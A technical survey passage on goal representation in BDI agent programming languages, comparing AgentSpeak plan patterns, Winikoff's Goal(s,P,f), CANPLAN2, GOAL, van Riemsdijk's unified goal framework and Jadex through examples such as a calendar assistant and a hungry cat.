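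In 1992 OASIS was handling simulated peak traffic of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. Rao and Georgeff report that by 1995 it was receiving live radar data in trials alongside the existing system, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. According to an undated project page, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, the prototype successfully completed operational tests in April 1995.

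This is good evidence that event-triggered plans can keep up with a busy airport, but much weaker evidence that they improved the traffic. The project page gives no figure for the delay saved, and the commercial version was still in development when the page appeared. OASIS only advised a human controller, who chose among its suggestions and could overrule them. A search algorithm found the landing order and conventional code estimated arrival times, so some of the hardest work was done outside the plans. Ljungberg and Lucas mention two conventional programs already in use, at Frankfurt and at Orly near Paris. Both handled only a single runway and offered less advice than OASIS, but the one at Orly also monitored each aircraft's progress.

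Rao and Georgeff argue more directly for the programming style. In a simulation of air combat, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. They attribute such gains partly to programmers being able to add a plan without rewriting the others. Because the comparison is with FORTRAN, it doesn't show whether an agent with a fuller representation of its goals would have been at least as easy to change.

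### What was the plan for?

The plan for checking an aircraft's progress also shows the main weakness of the position. The plan is meant to get the aircraft onto the runway at the assigned time, but nothing in it states that purpose. An arrival at a checkpoint triggers the plan, and its body compares two numbers. A programmer can see what the plan is for, but the agent has only the trigger and the steps. Georgeff and Lansky had noticed this in their robot, whose procedures for avoiding obstacles responded only to facts. They described the goal of staying safe as implicit.

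Bordini and colleagues argue that this makes plans harder to reuse as well as to interpret. Their example is a plan for making tea whose trigger is the event "thirsty". The same recipe would work for a guest who wants tea, but only thirst triggers the plan. It would be better to have thirst create the goal of having tea, and to make that goal the plan's trigger.

Plans with a goal as their trigger do better, but only slightly. The name of the assistant's goal, booked(m1), looks like a description of the result, but the interpreter uses it as a label for finding plans. If P1 runs to the end and the calendar server then loses the entry, the assistant has still finished with the goal. More generally, De Silva and colleagues point out that a change of belief does not normally lead an agent to drop a procedural goal.

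### Declarative goals from ordinary plans

Hübner and colleagues reply that AgentSpeak can already express what is missing. Programmers do not need a new kind of goal, only a standard way of writing plans, which they call a plan pattern. Their basic pattern turns the assistant's label into a description by adding two plans and a test:

```
+!booked(M) : booked(M)      <- true.
+!booked(M) : free_hour(M,H) <- enter(M,H); invite(M,H); ?booked(M).
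+booked(M)  : true           <- .dropGoal(booked(M), true).
```

The first plan does nothing if the assistant already believes the meeting is booked. The second is P1 with a test at the end, so it now fails if the entry is missing. The third runs when the assistant comes to believe the meeting is booked, whoever booked it, and ends the work on that goal. P2 gets the same final test. Jason's preprocessor can generate all this from a short instruction.

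Other patterns determine how long the agent keeps pursuing a goal. In the table, g is the goal, f is a reason to think it impossible, and m is the motive for it.

| Pattern | Characteristic plan | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | -!g : true <- !g | When a plan fails, it tries again |
| Blind commitment | +!g : true <- !g | It keeps trying even when no other plan is applicable |
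| Single-minded commitment | +f : true <- .dropGoal(g, false) | It gives up, and reports failure, if a key participant has left the company |
| Relativised commitment | -m : true <- .dropGoal(g, true) | It stops, and reports success, if the user no longer wants the meeting |
| Maintenance | -g : true <- !g | It books the meeting again if the booking disappears |

The reply is right that AgentSpeak can express such goals. An assistant with these plans can notice when it has succeeded, recognise when to stop and restore a lost booking, without any change to the definition of the language. The plans implement the persistent goals of Cohen and Levesque's logic in a few lines of code.

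The backtracking pattern can loop, as it did with Ben, so Hübner and colleagues offer a variant that records each attempt and never uses the same plan twice for one goal. Relativised commitment has a less obvious problem. Suppose a plan to launch a project includes booking the meeting and then ordering lunch for it. If the user cancels the meeting, the pattern ends the booking "with success", so Jason continues the plan and orders the lunch.

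The patterns also spread the goal over several plans. Belief changes trigger the plans that respond to +booked(M), to f and to the loss of m, just as they trigger the plan for making tea. Only the programmer or the preprocessor treats these plans as parts of one goal. Hübner and colleagues left the effect on debugging for later work, along with goals that require two conditions to hold at the same time.

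### Plans that contain their own reactions

Bordini and Hübner later changed the plan itself. With Rem Collier and Alessandro Ricci, they published the new design as an extended abstract in 2020 and also wrote a full version. Every plan in the library must now have a goal as its trigger, and the reactions that serve this goal go inside the plan. For the assistant, one might look like this:

```
Goal            booked(M)
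Context         the assistant knows who must attend
Goal condition  the meeting is in every calendar
Body            !hour_freed(M); enter(M,H); invite(M,H)
Subplans        the ways of achieving hour_freed(M)
Reactive rules  if a participant drops out, look for another hour
```

The interpreter works differently in two ways. First, at the start of each turn it tests the goal conditions in every intention, beginning at the bottom of the stack because dropping a goal there also removes everything above it. These tests take some computing time but spare the agent unnecessary actions. Second, when a belief changes, the interpreter searches each intention for a matching rule and adds the rule's body to that intention. If the assistant is booking three meetings and Ben falls ill, it can respond differently for each booking. Once a booking is complete, its rules no longer apply.

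The drawback is that an agent without a relevant goal does not react at all. A cleaning robot that should always return to its charger needs a standing goal of keeping its battery above some level, and the plan for that goal must contain the reaction. Bordini and colleagues accept this because they think that reactive behaviour always serves some task and that the programmer should state which one.

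The test of the design used the contract net protocol, in which one agent announces a task, collects bids and awards a contract. One initiator ran many of these auctions at once with eleven participants. Bidding closed when everyone had answered or after four seconds. The extended version of Jason took less total time than ordinary Jason, and that time grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

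Part of that gain arose because the ordinary program checked its plans for handling bids while it was still sending out announcements, and had to search all its active intentions to avoid awarding a contract twice. Bordini and colleagues concede that the speed-up could be specific to this application. In a second, fairer comparison, they extended another platform, ASTRA, and ran almost identical programs on the old and new versions. The new version was again faster. But both experiments use a protocol that suits the design well, since bids matter only while the initiator is collecting them. The results make it unlikely that the extra checks are prohibitively slow, but they don't show how the design would perform in a large system, which Bordini and colleagues have yet to build.

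The Jason program also shows that an explicit goal may contain very little. The initiator's goal of collecting bids has the goal condition "false", which no belief can satisfy, and a separate command ends the goal when the answers are in or the time is up. The interpreter can therefore match a reaction to the goal it serves, but it has no description of the state that would achieve that goal.

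## Goals as explicit descriptions of the state to be reached

Winikoff and colleagues argue that an agent needs a description of the state its goal is meant to bring about so that it can check whether it has achieved the goal, whether the goal has become impossible, and whether two goals interfere with each other. They add that working systems that omit this description conflict with BDI theory, in which an agent drops a goal once it has achieved it or can no longer do so.

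An explicit description of the goal also lets an agent distinguish a failed plan from a failed goal. Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, notes that interference from the environment may cause an agent to complete a plan and still miss its goal. It may also make a plan impossible to carry out while the goal remains achievable. The calendar assistant had both problems in AgentSpeak, the first when the server lost the entry and the second when Ben refused to move his engagement.

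Winikoff and colleagues keep the written plans as well, since looking up a plan is a quick way to act. Requiring a goal to come with plans also discourages goals the agent has no means of achieving, such as making it stop raining.

### Goal(s, P, f)

Their construct, Goal(s, P, f), means "achieve s using P, failing if f becomes true". P is a set of plans, each with a condition that says when the agent may use it. The success condition s and the failure condition f are tests on the agent's beliefs, and they must never both be true. For the assistant, the goal might be:

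```
Goal( s:  the meeting is in every calendar,
      P:  { the calendars share a free hour:   use it;
            they share none:                   make an hour free },
      f:  a required participant has left the company )
```

The agent executes it as follows.

1. It tests s and f. If it already believes s, the goal succeeds, and if it believes f, the goal fails. In either case it runs no plan.
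2. Otherwise it picks a plan whose condition holds and starts to run it.
3. If it comes to believe s or f part-way through, it stops the plan there and the goal ends.
4. If the plan fails, it tries the other applicable plans in P. If a plan finishes without making s or f true, or no plan is left to try, it starts again with the full set.

Winikoff and colleagues state the result as a condition on the sequence of states that the agent passes through, where ⊨ means "makes true":

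```
either  S0, S1, ..., Sn    with Sn ⊨ s ∨ f, and no earlier state making s ∨ f true
or      S0, S1, S2, ...    without end, and no state making s ∨ f true
```

The goal therefore ends at the first state in which s or f is true, and the end of a plan never ends the goal by itself.

Step 3 needs an extra mechanism when goals contain subgoals. Winikoff and colleagues provide one in a small language called CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation). Each goal adds its s and f to a list of conditions to watch. When one of these conditions becomes true, it triggers an exception, which passes up through the subgoals to the goal that listed the condition. Suppose a colleague books the meeting while the assistant is still trying to free an hour. The exception removes the unachieved subgoal of freeing an hour, along with the plan that called for it, and the assistant stops writing to Ben.

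### Five properties of a rational agent's goals

Winikoff and colleagues designed the construct to give goals five properties, and compared three earlier approaches against these properties: Rao and Georgeff's logic; a 1995 logic by Bernd van Linder and colleagues, in which an agent selects goals from its unfulfilled preferences; and GOAL, the programming language that de Boer and colleagues introduced.

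| Property | Requirement | Rao and Georgeff | van Linder | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | The agent drops a goal only when it succeeds or for a good reason | Depends on the commitment strategy | Yes | No |
| Unachieved | It drops a goal once s is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible | It drops a goal once the goal is impossible, or more generally once f is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent | It does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time | Yes | Yes | No |
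| Known | It knows which goals it has | Yes | Yes | No |

The rules for running Goal(s, P, f) guarantee the first three properties, and a stored list of current goals provides the last. Consistency needs a separate check because Goal(s, P, f) does not compare goals with each other.

The comparison overstates GOAL's ability to drop impossible goals and understates its persistence. GOAL rejects logically contradictory goals, but by default its agents drop a goal only when they believe they have achieved it. A GOAL agent would keep trying to arrange a meeting with someone who had left the company, unless the programmer told it when to stop.

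### The hungry cat

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the construct with a hungry cat that believes there is food on a table. Its success condition is that there is food where it is, and its failure condition is that there is no food anywhere. Its plan is to look around, work out a route and follow it, which at first means jumping onto a chair and from there to the table. What the cat should do depends on what happens next:

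| What happens | The plan | The goal | What the cat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is already at the food | Never starts | Achieved | Nothing more |
| A person moves the chair while the cat is on it | Fails | Still open | Looks around again and finds a route along a shelf |
| There turns out to be food on the shelf | Unfinished | Achieved | Eats there and abandons the rest of the route |
| The person moves the food, and not the chair | Succeeds | Still open | Looks for the food again |
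| The person takes all the food away | Stops | Failed | Gives up |

In the three middle cases, an AgentSpeak cat without any of the plan patterns would lose its goal when the chair moved, walk past the food on the shelf, and stop at the empty table because its plan was complete.

Even with Goal(s, P, f), the moved-food case works only if the cat notices that the food has gone, because the success condition tests the cat's beliefs. If the cat lands on the table still believing that the food is there, it believes it has reached the food, and the goal succeeds even though the table is empty. The failure condition can also be met too early. Logic programming languages such as Prolog usually treat anything a program cannot prove as false. If the failure condition is tested this way, a cat that has not yet looked around will conclude that there is no food and give up immediately.

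### GOAL, a language without plans

GOAL stores descriptions of desired states and has no plans at all. An agent has a belief base and a goal base, both containing formulas in the same logical language, and a set of rules for choosing actions. Each rule tests the beliefs and goals together and permits one action. De Boer and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys books online. Its rules, slightly paraphrased, use B for "the agent believes" and G for "the agent has the goal":

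```
B(on the user's home page or the cart page) ∧ G(bought(book))   → do(go to the shop)
B(on the shop's main page) ∧ ¬B(in_cart(book)) ∧ G(bought(book)) → do(search for book)
B(on the page for book) ∧ G(bought(book))                       → do(put book in cart)
B(in_cart(book)) ∧ G(bought(book))                              → do(pay)
```

The agent starts on the user's home page with the goal of having bought two books. The rules do not specify which book to find first, or whether to pay for both at once. Once the agent believes it has bought a book, GOAL deletes the goal of buying it, and the rules for that book no longer apply.

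Because goals are formulas, de Boer and colleagues can reason about them in a logic that matches the program. They prove that this agent will eventually believe it has bought both books. The proof divides the job into seven steps, such as getting from the home page to the shop. For each step, they must show that at least one action completes it and that every other action either completes it or leaves the agent where it was. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps considering every action, so it must eventually take one that completes the step. This approach connects a program to a logic of goals more directly than the event-based languages do. But the proof concerns only the agent's beliefs, and it assumes that paying leads the agent to believe it has bought the book. If the shop accepts the payment and then cancels the order, the proof's conclusion still holds even though the user has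 no book.

GOAL also avoids some of the problems of the possible-worlds account. A goal leads to further goals only if they follow from it logically, so a patient who wants a filling and believes that it will hurt does not acquire the goal of pain. No logical truth can be a goal, because the agent already believes every logical truth. The agent may hold two goals that cannot both be true at once, since it might achieve them at different times. But an agent with the goal of having the meeting in every calendar still has the goal that either the meeting is in every calendar or the office burns down, unless it already believes that one of these is true.

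GOAL's main drawback is that it lacks plans. Winikoff and colleagues object that a GOAL agent can only react, because its programmer can't write a sequence of steps. The bookshop agent gets its steps in the right order because it can work out from the current web page where it is, but the calendar assistant has no such guide. A rule that lets it ask Ben whenever his engagement blocks the meeting would still let it ask after he had refused, so the programmer would have to add a record of the refusal, as in AgentSpeak. De Boer and colleagues wanted to add plans, but saw that the agent would then have to keep track of which goals it already had a plan for. Even without plans, GOAL has been used beyond the bookshop example. *GOAL-DTU* (2020) describes a team of agents built for the Multi-Agent Programming Contest.

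### Trying for ever

The definition of Goal(s, P, f) allows a run that never ends, and whether this is sensible depends on f. Suppose Ben's engagement is the only obstacle, the meeting cannot wait and Ben refuses every request. Nobody has left the company, so f is false, and the assistant keeps asking him. If the programmer added "Ben has refused" to f, the assistant would give up at his first refusal, even if the meeting could have waited a week. An agent with explicit goals can therefore recognise that a goal is impossible only under conditions its programmer anticipated.

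The construct also leaves the programmer to make sure that the plans suit the goal. Khan lists this among the weaknesses of such languages, which often do not require an agent's plans to be consistent with its declarative goals. If someone attached a tea-making plan to the goal of booking a meeting, the assistant would make tea repeatedly, and nothing in the rules would reveal the mistake.

Winikoff and colleagues concede that programmers could get the same behaviour from existing BDI systems, as Hübner and colleagues later showed in detail with their plan patterns. Winikoff and colleagues defend the construct mainly because it lets an agent reason about several goals together. If each goal carries its own s and f, a program can compare two goals before acting on either, and might find that achieving one would make the other fail. The 2002 paper only sketches these comparisons. The argument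 for a separate construct therefore depends more on what agents might later do with the descriptions than on the cat's behaviour.

### The thirsty agent

Persistence causes a different problem when a goal is only a means to another goal. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), Sardina and Padgham describe an agent that wants to quench its thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda. At the shop, the soda has sold out, but there is bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the goal of quenching its thirst because its current intention cannot continue. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. Sardina and Padgham want the agent to give up on soda and buy water.

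CAN goes wrong because a goal with an unmet success condition can always restart, so it never gets stuck and the agent never tries the alternatives for the goal above it. Sardina and Padgham change the rules for restarting in a new version of the language, CANPLAN2. They write P1 ▷ P2 for "try P1, and fall back on P2 if P1 fails".

1. It has two plans for quenching its thirst, and chooses soda while keeping water in reserve: soda ▷ water.
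2. The soda plan contains the goal of having a can of soda. The agent stores the plans for this goal twice, with one copy to run and the other to restart from.
3. The soda has sold out, so the running copy cannot continue. The agent replaces it with the stored copy, but none of the plans for getting soda is applicable.
4. CANPLAN2 permits another restart only if the running copy differs from the stored one. The two are now identical, so the goal is blocked.
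5. The soda plan cannot continue while its subgoal is blocked. The agent checks its reserve, finds that it can buy water, and drops the soda plan.

If the shop had no water either, the agent would wait, because another of the new rules lets it abandon a blocked plan only if it can start an alternative immediately. It would keep the goal of having soda and could buy some when a delivery arrived. Under the earlier rules, it could have dropped the soda plan before discovering that it had no alternative.

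A CANPLAN2 agent also checks all its active goals at the end of every cycle. In CAN, the agent tests success and failure conditions only for the intention it is currently executing, so it may keep an already achieved goal in another intention. Sardina and Padgham prove that if a CANPLAN2 agent starts without any goals that it believes achieved or failed, it will have no such goals at the end of any later cycle.

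They also prove that the agent tries everything it can at the lower levels before changing its approach higher up. With one exception for planning, it considers a new strategy for a goal only when every subgoal below is blocked and has no applicable alternative. Another theorem lists all the reasons for which the agent can drop a declarative goal:

- It believes that it has achieved the goal, or that the failure condition is true.
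- A goal higher up has succeeded or failed, so the subgoal no longer serves a purpose.
- The goal is blocked, and there is another way to achieve a goal higher up.
- The goal is part of a larger planning task that has no solution.

These results concern the rules of the language, so they apply to any program written in it. But they still depend on the agent's beliefs, and they do not guarantee that the agent will ever stop trying. The thirsty agent moves on because its plans for buying soda no longer apply, but the plan for asking Ben may still apply after every refusal. If the following week is full too, the assistant then asks him again. Its goal is never blocked, so it never considers an alternative higher up the tree, such as holding the meeting without him. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this risk of overcommitment. Their rules rest on the assumption that when a plan's condition is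 true, there is good reason to expect the plan to work.

### Looking ahead before acting

CANPLAN2 takes its name from CANPLAN, a version of CAN that Sardina and Padgham developed with Lavindra de Silva in 2006. CANPLAN lets a programmer mark part of a program for planning. Before acting on that part, the agent searches for a way to complete it, using its plan library and descriptions of what each action requires and changes. If there is none, a CANPLAN2 agent abandons the planning task without acting on it. Before asking three people to move their engagements, the assistant could use this to check that the resulting hour would suit everyone.

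Such planning brings back some of the searching that Georgeff and Lansky wanted to avoid, but only where the programmer asks for it. It is also limited by what the agent knows. It would not have saved the thirsty agent a wasted trip, because the agent learnt that the soda had sold out only when it reached the shop. Agents therefore still need to restart and switch between plans during execution, although CANPLAN2 turns both off during the search. In 2011 Sardina and Padgham published a longer account of a language that combines failure handling, declarative goals and planning.

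CAN, CANPLAN2 and the first published version of GOAL support only achievement goals. A programmer can use any of them to tell the assistant to get the meeting into every calendar, but none has a type of goal for keeping it there.

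## One definition for every type of goal

A user may want the calendar assistant to keep a meeting booked, find out whether Ben is free on Tuesday, or send a reminder. By 2008, BDI platforms had separate types of goal for these jobs, each with its own rules. That year, van Riemsdijk and colleagues proposed one definition covering all the types and one mechanism to run them. They define a goal by the traces an agent prefers, so a goal can concern a single moment, a stretch of time or the actions themselves.

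### Four types of goal

Their taxonomy sorts goals by what they are about:

```
GOAL
 +-- about actions (procedural)
 |     +-- PERFORM    carry out certain actions
 +-- about states (declarative)
       +-- a single state
       |     +-- ACHIEVE    bring a condition about
       |     +-- QUERY      find out whether a condition holds
       +-- many states
             +-- MAINTAIN   keep a condition true
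```

Each type of goal corresponds to a formula that is true on the traces the agent prefers. In the table, B means "the agent believes", and done(a) means "the agent has just carried out action a".

| Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve φ | ◇φ | The meeting gets into every calendar |
| Query φ | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) | The assistant finds out whether Ben is free on Tuesday |
| Maintain φ | □φ | The user never has two meetings at the same hour |
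| Perform a | ◇done(a) | The assistant sends a reminder |

Other properties of traces can define goals. If the assistant moves a meeting, the user may want it to tell the participants at some point afterwards. This goal concerns actions, but it isn't a plan, because it leaves open what else the assistant does and in what order. A goal can also be about another agent, such as Ben coming to believe the meeting is on Tuesday. Temporal formulas are common in other research on agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses them for tasks such as one where a repair robot must either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report it.

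Cohen and Levesque's logic also uses sequences of events, but it derives all of an agent's goals from one set of chosen worlds. In this definition each goal has its own set of traces, so the assistant can have two goals that no single trace satisfies, and the logical consequences of a goal are not all goals themselves.

### Goals and specifications

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as an attitude towards preferred traces that the agent has also "chosen to put effort into bringing about". The agent uses the goal when it decides what to do. A formula that picks out acceptable traces does not by itself give the agent a goal. For example, engineers verifying software might write a formula specifying that the assistant never double-books the user, and then check the program against this requirement without the program containing any record of it.

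If the goal is only in the specification, the assistant has nothing to work from when a plan fails and it needs another approach. The definition stretches the idea of effort to cover suspended goals, on the grounds that the agent will return to them when it is possible and useful.

Lars Braubach and Alexander Pokahr, who helped develop the Jadex agent platform, think the definition is too narrow. *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* describes an agent with an order to sell a book at an acceptable price before a deadline. The agent has no plan for selling the book and waits for buyers to approach it. Braubach and Pokahr call its goal an interest goal. While active, such a goal still affects the agent's behaviour, because it can keep the agent from pursuing less important goals that conflict with it.

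This objection is stronger against the 2008 mechanism, which requires a plan for every active goal, than against the definition. Holding back from actions that would spoil the sale could reasonably count as effort. Braubach and Pokahr also argue that "preferred progressions" suits avoidance goals badly, since doing nothing may be better than any available action. But an agent can prefer a trace on which it does nothing. They propose replacing a strict definition with a list of useful properties of goals, such as persistence and the ability to be suspended. A designer can work from such a list, but can't use it to decide whether a particular formula is a goal or only a specification.

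### The parts of g(C, E, S, π)

The 2008 mechanism represents every goal with the same four parts:

```
g( C,    rules to test while the goal has an unfinished plan
   E,    rules to test while it has no plan, or has finished one
   S,    the goal's state: ACTIVE or SUSPENDED
   π )   what remains of the current plan; ε if nothing remains
```

Each rule in C and E pairs a condition on the agent's beliefs with one of three actions: ACTIVATE, SUSPEND or DROP. The success and failure conditions of Winikoff and colleagues' Goal(s, P, f) become ordinary rules in these two sets. To define a different type of goal, a programmer changes only the rules in C and E.

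| Step | When the agent can take it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | The goal is among those the agent may adopt | The goal becomes SUSPENDED, with no plan |
| Activate | The goal is SUSPENDED and an ACTIVATE condition is true | It becomes ACTIVE and keeps any plan it had |
| Suspend | The goal is ACTIVE and a SUSPEND condition is true | It becomes SUSPENDED and keeps its plan |
| Drop | The goal is ACTIVE and a DROP condition is true | The goal and the rest of its plan disappear |
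| Plan | The goal is ACTIVE and has no plan | It gets a new plan |
| Execute | The goal is ACTIVE and has a plan | The agent carries out one step |
| Abandon the plan | The goal is ACTIVE and its plan cannot continue | The plan disappears but the goal remains |

The agent may plan or execute only if none of the relevant SUSPEND or DROP conditions is true, so it checks whether a goal is still worth pursuing before doing more work on it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write each step as a formal rule, with its requirements above a line and the resulting change below. For example, the rule for dropping a goal in the middle of a plan requires that part of the plan remains, that the goal is active, that C pairs some condition with DROP, and that the agent believes this condition. The rule then removes the goal from the agent's set of goals and leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

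The agent gets new plans from a function called mer (short for means-end reasoning), which takes the goal and the agent's beliefs as input. The framework does not specify how mer produces a plan, so it could look one up in a library or build one from basic actions.

### Four types from two sets of rules

With S and π set at adoption, choosing C and E is enough to define each type:

```
Achieve     A(s, f)   =  g( {⟨s ∨ f, DROP⟩},
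                            {⟨s ∨ f, DROP⟩, ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩} )

Achieve,    A'(s, f)  =  g( {},
finishing                   {⟨s ∨ f, DROP⟩, ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩} )
the plan

Perform     P         =  g( {},
                            {⟨succeeded(g), DROP⟩, ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩} )

Query                    A( known(φ), f )

Maintain    M(φ)      =  g( {},
                            {⟨φ, SUSPEND⟩, ⟨¬φ, ACTIVATE⟩} )
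```

An achievement goal should end as soon as the agent believes the goal has succeeded or failed, so the DROP rule goes in both C and E. The goal starts without a plan, so the rule that activates it goes in E. Removing the DROP rule from C gives the second version, in which the agent finishes its current plan before checking for success.

One of the assistant's plans enters the meeting in every calendar and then sends the invitations. If s is "the meeting is in every calendar", an assistant with goal A drops the goal after the first action and never sends the invitations. With A′ it sends them. But if a colleague books the meeting while the assistant is still writing to Ben, an assistant with A′ finishes that plan too. Including the invitations in s and using A avoids both problems.

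For a perform goal, the agent records succeeded(g) when a plan finishes without an error. The rule belongs in E because succeeded(g) can't be true while the plan is still running. A perform goal is thus an achievement goal of the A′ kind, with success defined as having completed a plan. A query goal is also an achievement goal. Its success condition, known(φ), is true if the agent believes φ or ¬φ, so the assistant doesn't need to contact Ben if it already knows whether he is free.

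A maintenance goal stays suspended while φ is true, becomes active when the agent believes φ is false, and is never dropped. Because C is empty, the agent completes any repair it has begun. Suppose φ is "every participant can attend", Ben drops out, and he becomes available again while the assistant is negotiating a new time. The assistant continues the negotiation and may move the meeting unnecessarily. A programmer could also put the suspend and activate rules in C, so that the repair stops at once. But the half-finished plan would remain attached to the suspended goal, and the assistant might resume the negotiation about Ben when someone else dropped out.

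With M(φ), the agent only repairs violations. To prevent them, it may have to avoid an otherwise useful action, which requires predicting that action's effects. Simple tests on current beliefs can't do this. Many applications need goals that must never be violated. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) still separates these invariant goals, which an agent must respect at every moment, from the transient goals that drive its activity.

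### One goal, two plans

Suppose the assistant adopts A(s, f), where s is "the meeting is in every calendar" and f is "a required participant has left the company". Ben's engagement blocks the only possible hour this week.

| What happens | State | Remaining plan |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adopts the goal | SUSPENDED | ε |
| The condition "true" activates it | ACTIVE | ε |
| Neither s nor f is true, so mer supplies a plan | ACTIVE | Ask Ben to move; enter the meeting |
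| The assistant asks Ben | ACTIVE | Enter the meeting |
| Ben refuses. With no free hour, the plan cannot continue, and the assistant abandons it | ACTIVE | ε |
| Neither s nor f is true, so mer supplies another plan | ACTIVE | Read next week's calendars; enter the meeting |
| The assistant finds a free hour next week | ACTIVE | Enter the meeting |
| It enters the meeting and now believes s | ACTIVE | ε |
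| The DROP rule in E applies | Goal removed | – |

The assistant still has the user's goal after Ben refuses because it stores the goal separately from the plan. Under the same rules, the assistant would get another plan if the first one finished without making s or f true.

The retry works only because the assistant has recorded Ben's refusal. Since mer is a function of the goal and the beliefs, it must return the same plan if neither has changed. The framework also requires mer to return a plan every time, so it cannot represent an agent that has no plans left to try.

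### How long may a maintenance goal fail?

The formula given for a reactive maintenance goal is □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ is false, it will eventually be true. This is equivalent to the shorter formula □◇φ.

1. Take any moment on a trace that satisfies the original formula.
2. If φ is true at that moment, then ◇φ is also true, because "eventually" includes the present.
3. If φ is false at that moment, the original formula says that ◇φ is true.
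4. So ◇φ is true at every moment, which is what □◇φ means.
5. In the other direction, if ◇φ is true at every moment, it is true at the moments when φ is false, which is all the original formula requires.

On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ is true infinitely often, with no limit on the gaps between. The formula would be true even if the meeting were in the calendar only on day 1, day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a meeting on Tuesday will be in the calendar that day.

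van Riemsdijk and colleagues also give a version that is meant to end when a condition ψ becomes true, (□(¬φ → ◇φ)) U ψ. This has a different fault. Unless ψ is true at the start, the formula requires □(¬φ → ◇φ) to be true at the first moment, and "always" extends that requirement past ψ for ever. The corresponding settings of C and E do stop at ψ, so the mistake is in the formula and not in the mechanism.

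□◇φ is too demanding in one respect. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, by Baral, Eiter and colleagues, considers an agent that must keep a customer service inbox empty. If messages arrive faster than any agent could answer them, the inbox is never empty and the formula is false, however hard the agent works. The formula also can't distinguish this agent from one that ignores the messages, because it describes only what happens, not who caused it. It therefore omits the effort that the definition of a goal requires.

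Baral and colleagues propose a property called k-maintainability. Roughly, an agent k-maintains a condition if it can restore the condition within k steps whenever the environment does not interfere during those steps. This adds the missing time limit, and an agent can meet the definition even if constant interference prevents it from restoring the condition. Their algorithm finds a suitable policy or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time if the designer lists every state separately. The problem becomes much harder if the designer describes the states with variables, since twenty yes-or-no variables already produce about a million states.

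They note that temporal logic could express their property if it recorded whether the agent or the environment caused each change. The traces in the 2008 framework can include each agent's actions, so its definition of a goal allows a better maintenance formula.

### Schedule the meeting, then keep everyone available

The user wants the assistant to schedule a meeting and then make sure that the participants remain available until it takes place. Dastani and colleagues write this as:

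```
◇( ms ∧ (pa U mo) )

ms   the meeting is in the schedule
pa   the participants are available
mo   the meeting occurs
```

Their 2011 framework lets a programmer use six forms of temporal formula as goals. One is the achievement goal ◇φ. The other five require a condition to hold over a stretch of time:

| Form | Where φ must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | Everywhere | The user never has two meetings at once |
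| φ U τ | From the start until τ | No travel bookings until the budget has approval |
| ◇(τ ∧ □φ) | From some moment when τ is true, for ever | Once the project closes, its calendar stays empty |
| ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) | From some moment when τ is true until τ′ | The meeting goal above |
| □(τ → (φ U τ′)) | After every moment when τ is true, until τ′ | Whenever the money runs out, no travel bookings until a new budget has approval |

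Other researchers had allowed any temporal formula as a goal, but this requires extensive changes to an agent platform. Dastani and colleagues instead translate their forms into two basic goals that several platforms already support: A(φ), to achieve φ, and M(φ, τ), to keep φ true until τ. The meeting goal works like this:

1. The assistant adopts the temporal goal. The meeting is not yet in the schedule, so it suspends this goal and adopts the basic goal A(ms ∧ pa).
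2. It finds a time, schedules the meeting and confirms that everyone is available. A(ms ∧ pa) has succeeded, and the assistant drops it.
3. Since ms ∧ pa is now true, the temporal goal becomes active.
4. The assistant replaces the temporal goal with the basic goal M(pa, mo).
5. When the meeting occurs, it drops M(pa, mo).

The first basic goal includes pa as well as ms because the assistant can keep people available only if they are already available.

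Dastani and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs will satisfy the temporal formula, assuming that the basic goals already work. If A(φ) is active, the agent must eventually believe φ. If M(φ, τ) is active, the agent must believe φ at every moment until it believes τ, and τ must eventually come true unless the goal is to maintain φ for ever. For the travel goal, this means assuming that the finance office will approve the budget, even though the assistant may have no influence over it. The proof shows that the translation introduces no errors of its own, but gives no reason to expect that a particular assistant will get the meeting scheduled.

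The assumption about maintenance also removes the most interesting part of the example, in which a key participant drops out and the assistant negotiates a new time. If M(pa, mo) works as assumed, nobody drops out. If the assumption fails, a rule in the framework suspends M(pa, mo) until the participants are available again. The temporal goal no longer exists by then, so under the standard rules the assistant has no goal of finding another time. A programmer would have to add one, perhaps with the reactive maintenance goal of 2008.

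The formula is also weaker than its description in words, and it requires less of the assistant than the steps above. "Until" requires nothing of pa if mo is already true, so pa U mo is true at the moment the meeting occurs. If the meeting is still in the schedule at that moment, the whole formula is true, even if Ben was unavailable all week.

### A cleaning robot in Jadex

Jadex had a unified model of goals, and a working program, before the 2008 framework. *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* (Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the model with a simulated robot that cleans a building such as a museum by day and patrols it at night. All the robot's goals share one life cycle. After adoption, a goal is an option, active or suspended. The robot can choose an option but not a suspended goal, whose context condition is false, as the patrol goal's is during the day. The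 2008 framework merges the option and suspended states for simplicity.

Within the active state, each type of goal has its own state machine. An achievement goal fails if no plans remain and none has succeeded, so Jadex can represent the dead end that the 2008 framework cannot. If some plans have succeeded but the robot cannot tell whether it has reached its target, the result is "unknown". A maintenance goal waits in an idle state until its condition fails, and becomes "unmaintainable" if the robot has no plan left to restore that condition.

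A maintenance goal may need two conditions, as the robot's battery shows. If the goal is to keep the charge at 20% or above, the robot goes to the charging station when the charge falls below 20% and leaves as soon as it reaches 20% again. Jadex therefore allows a separate target condition, here a charge of 100%, that the robot must meet before it stops charging. The 2008 goal M(φ) instead avoids the early departure by letting the robot finish its charging plan.

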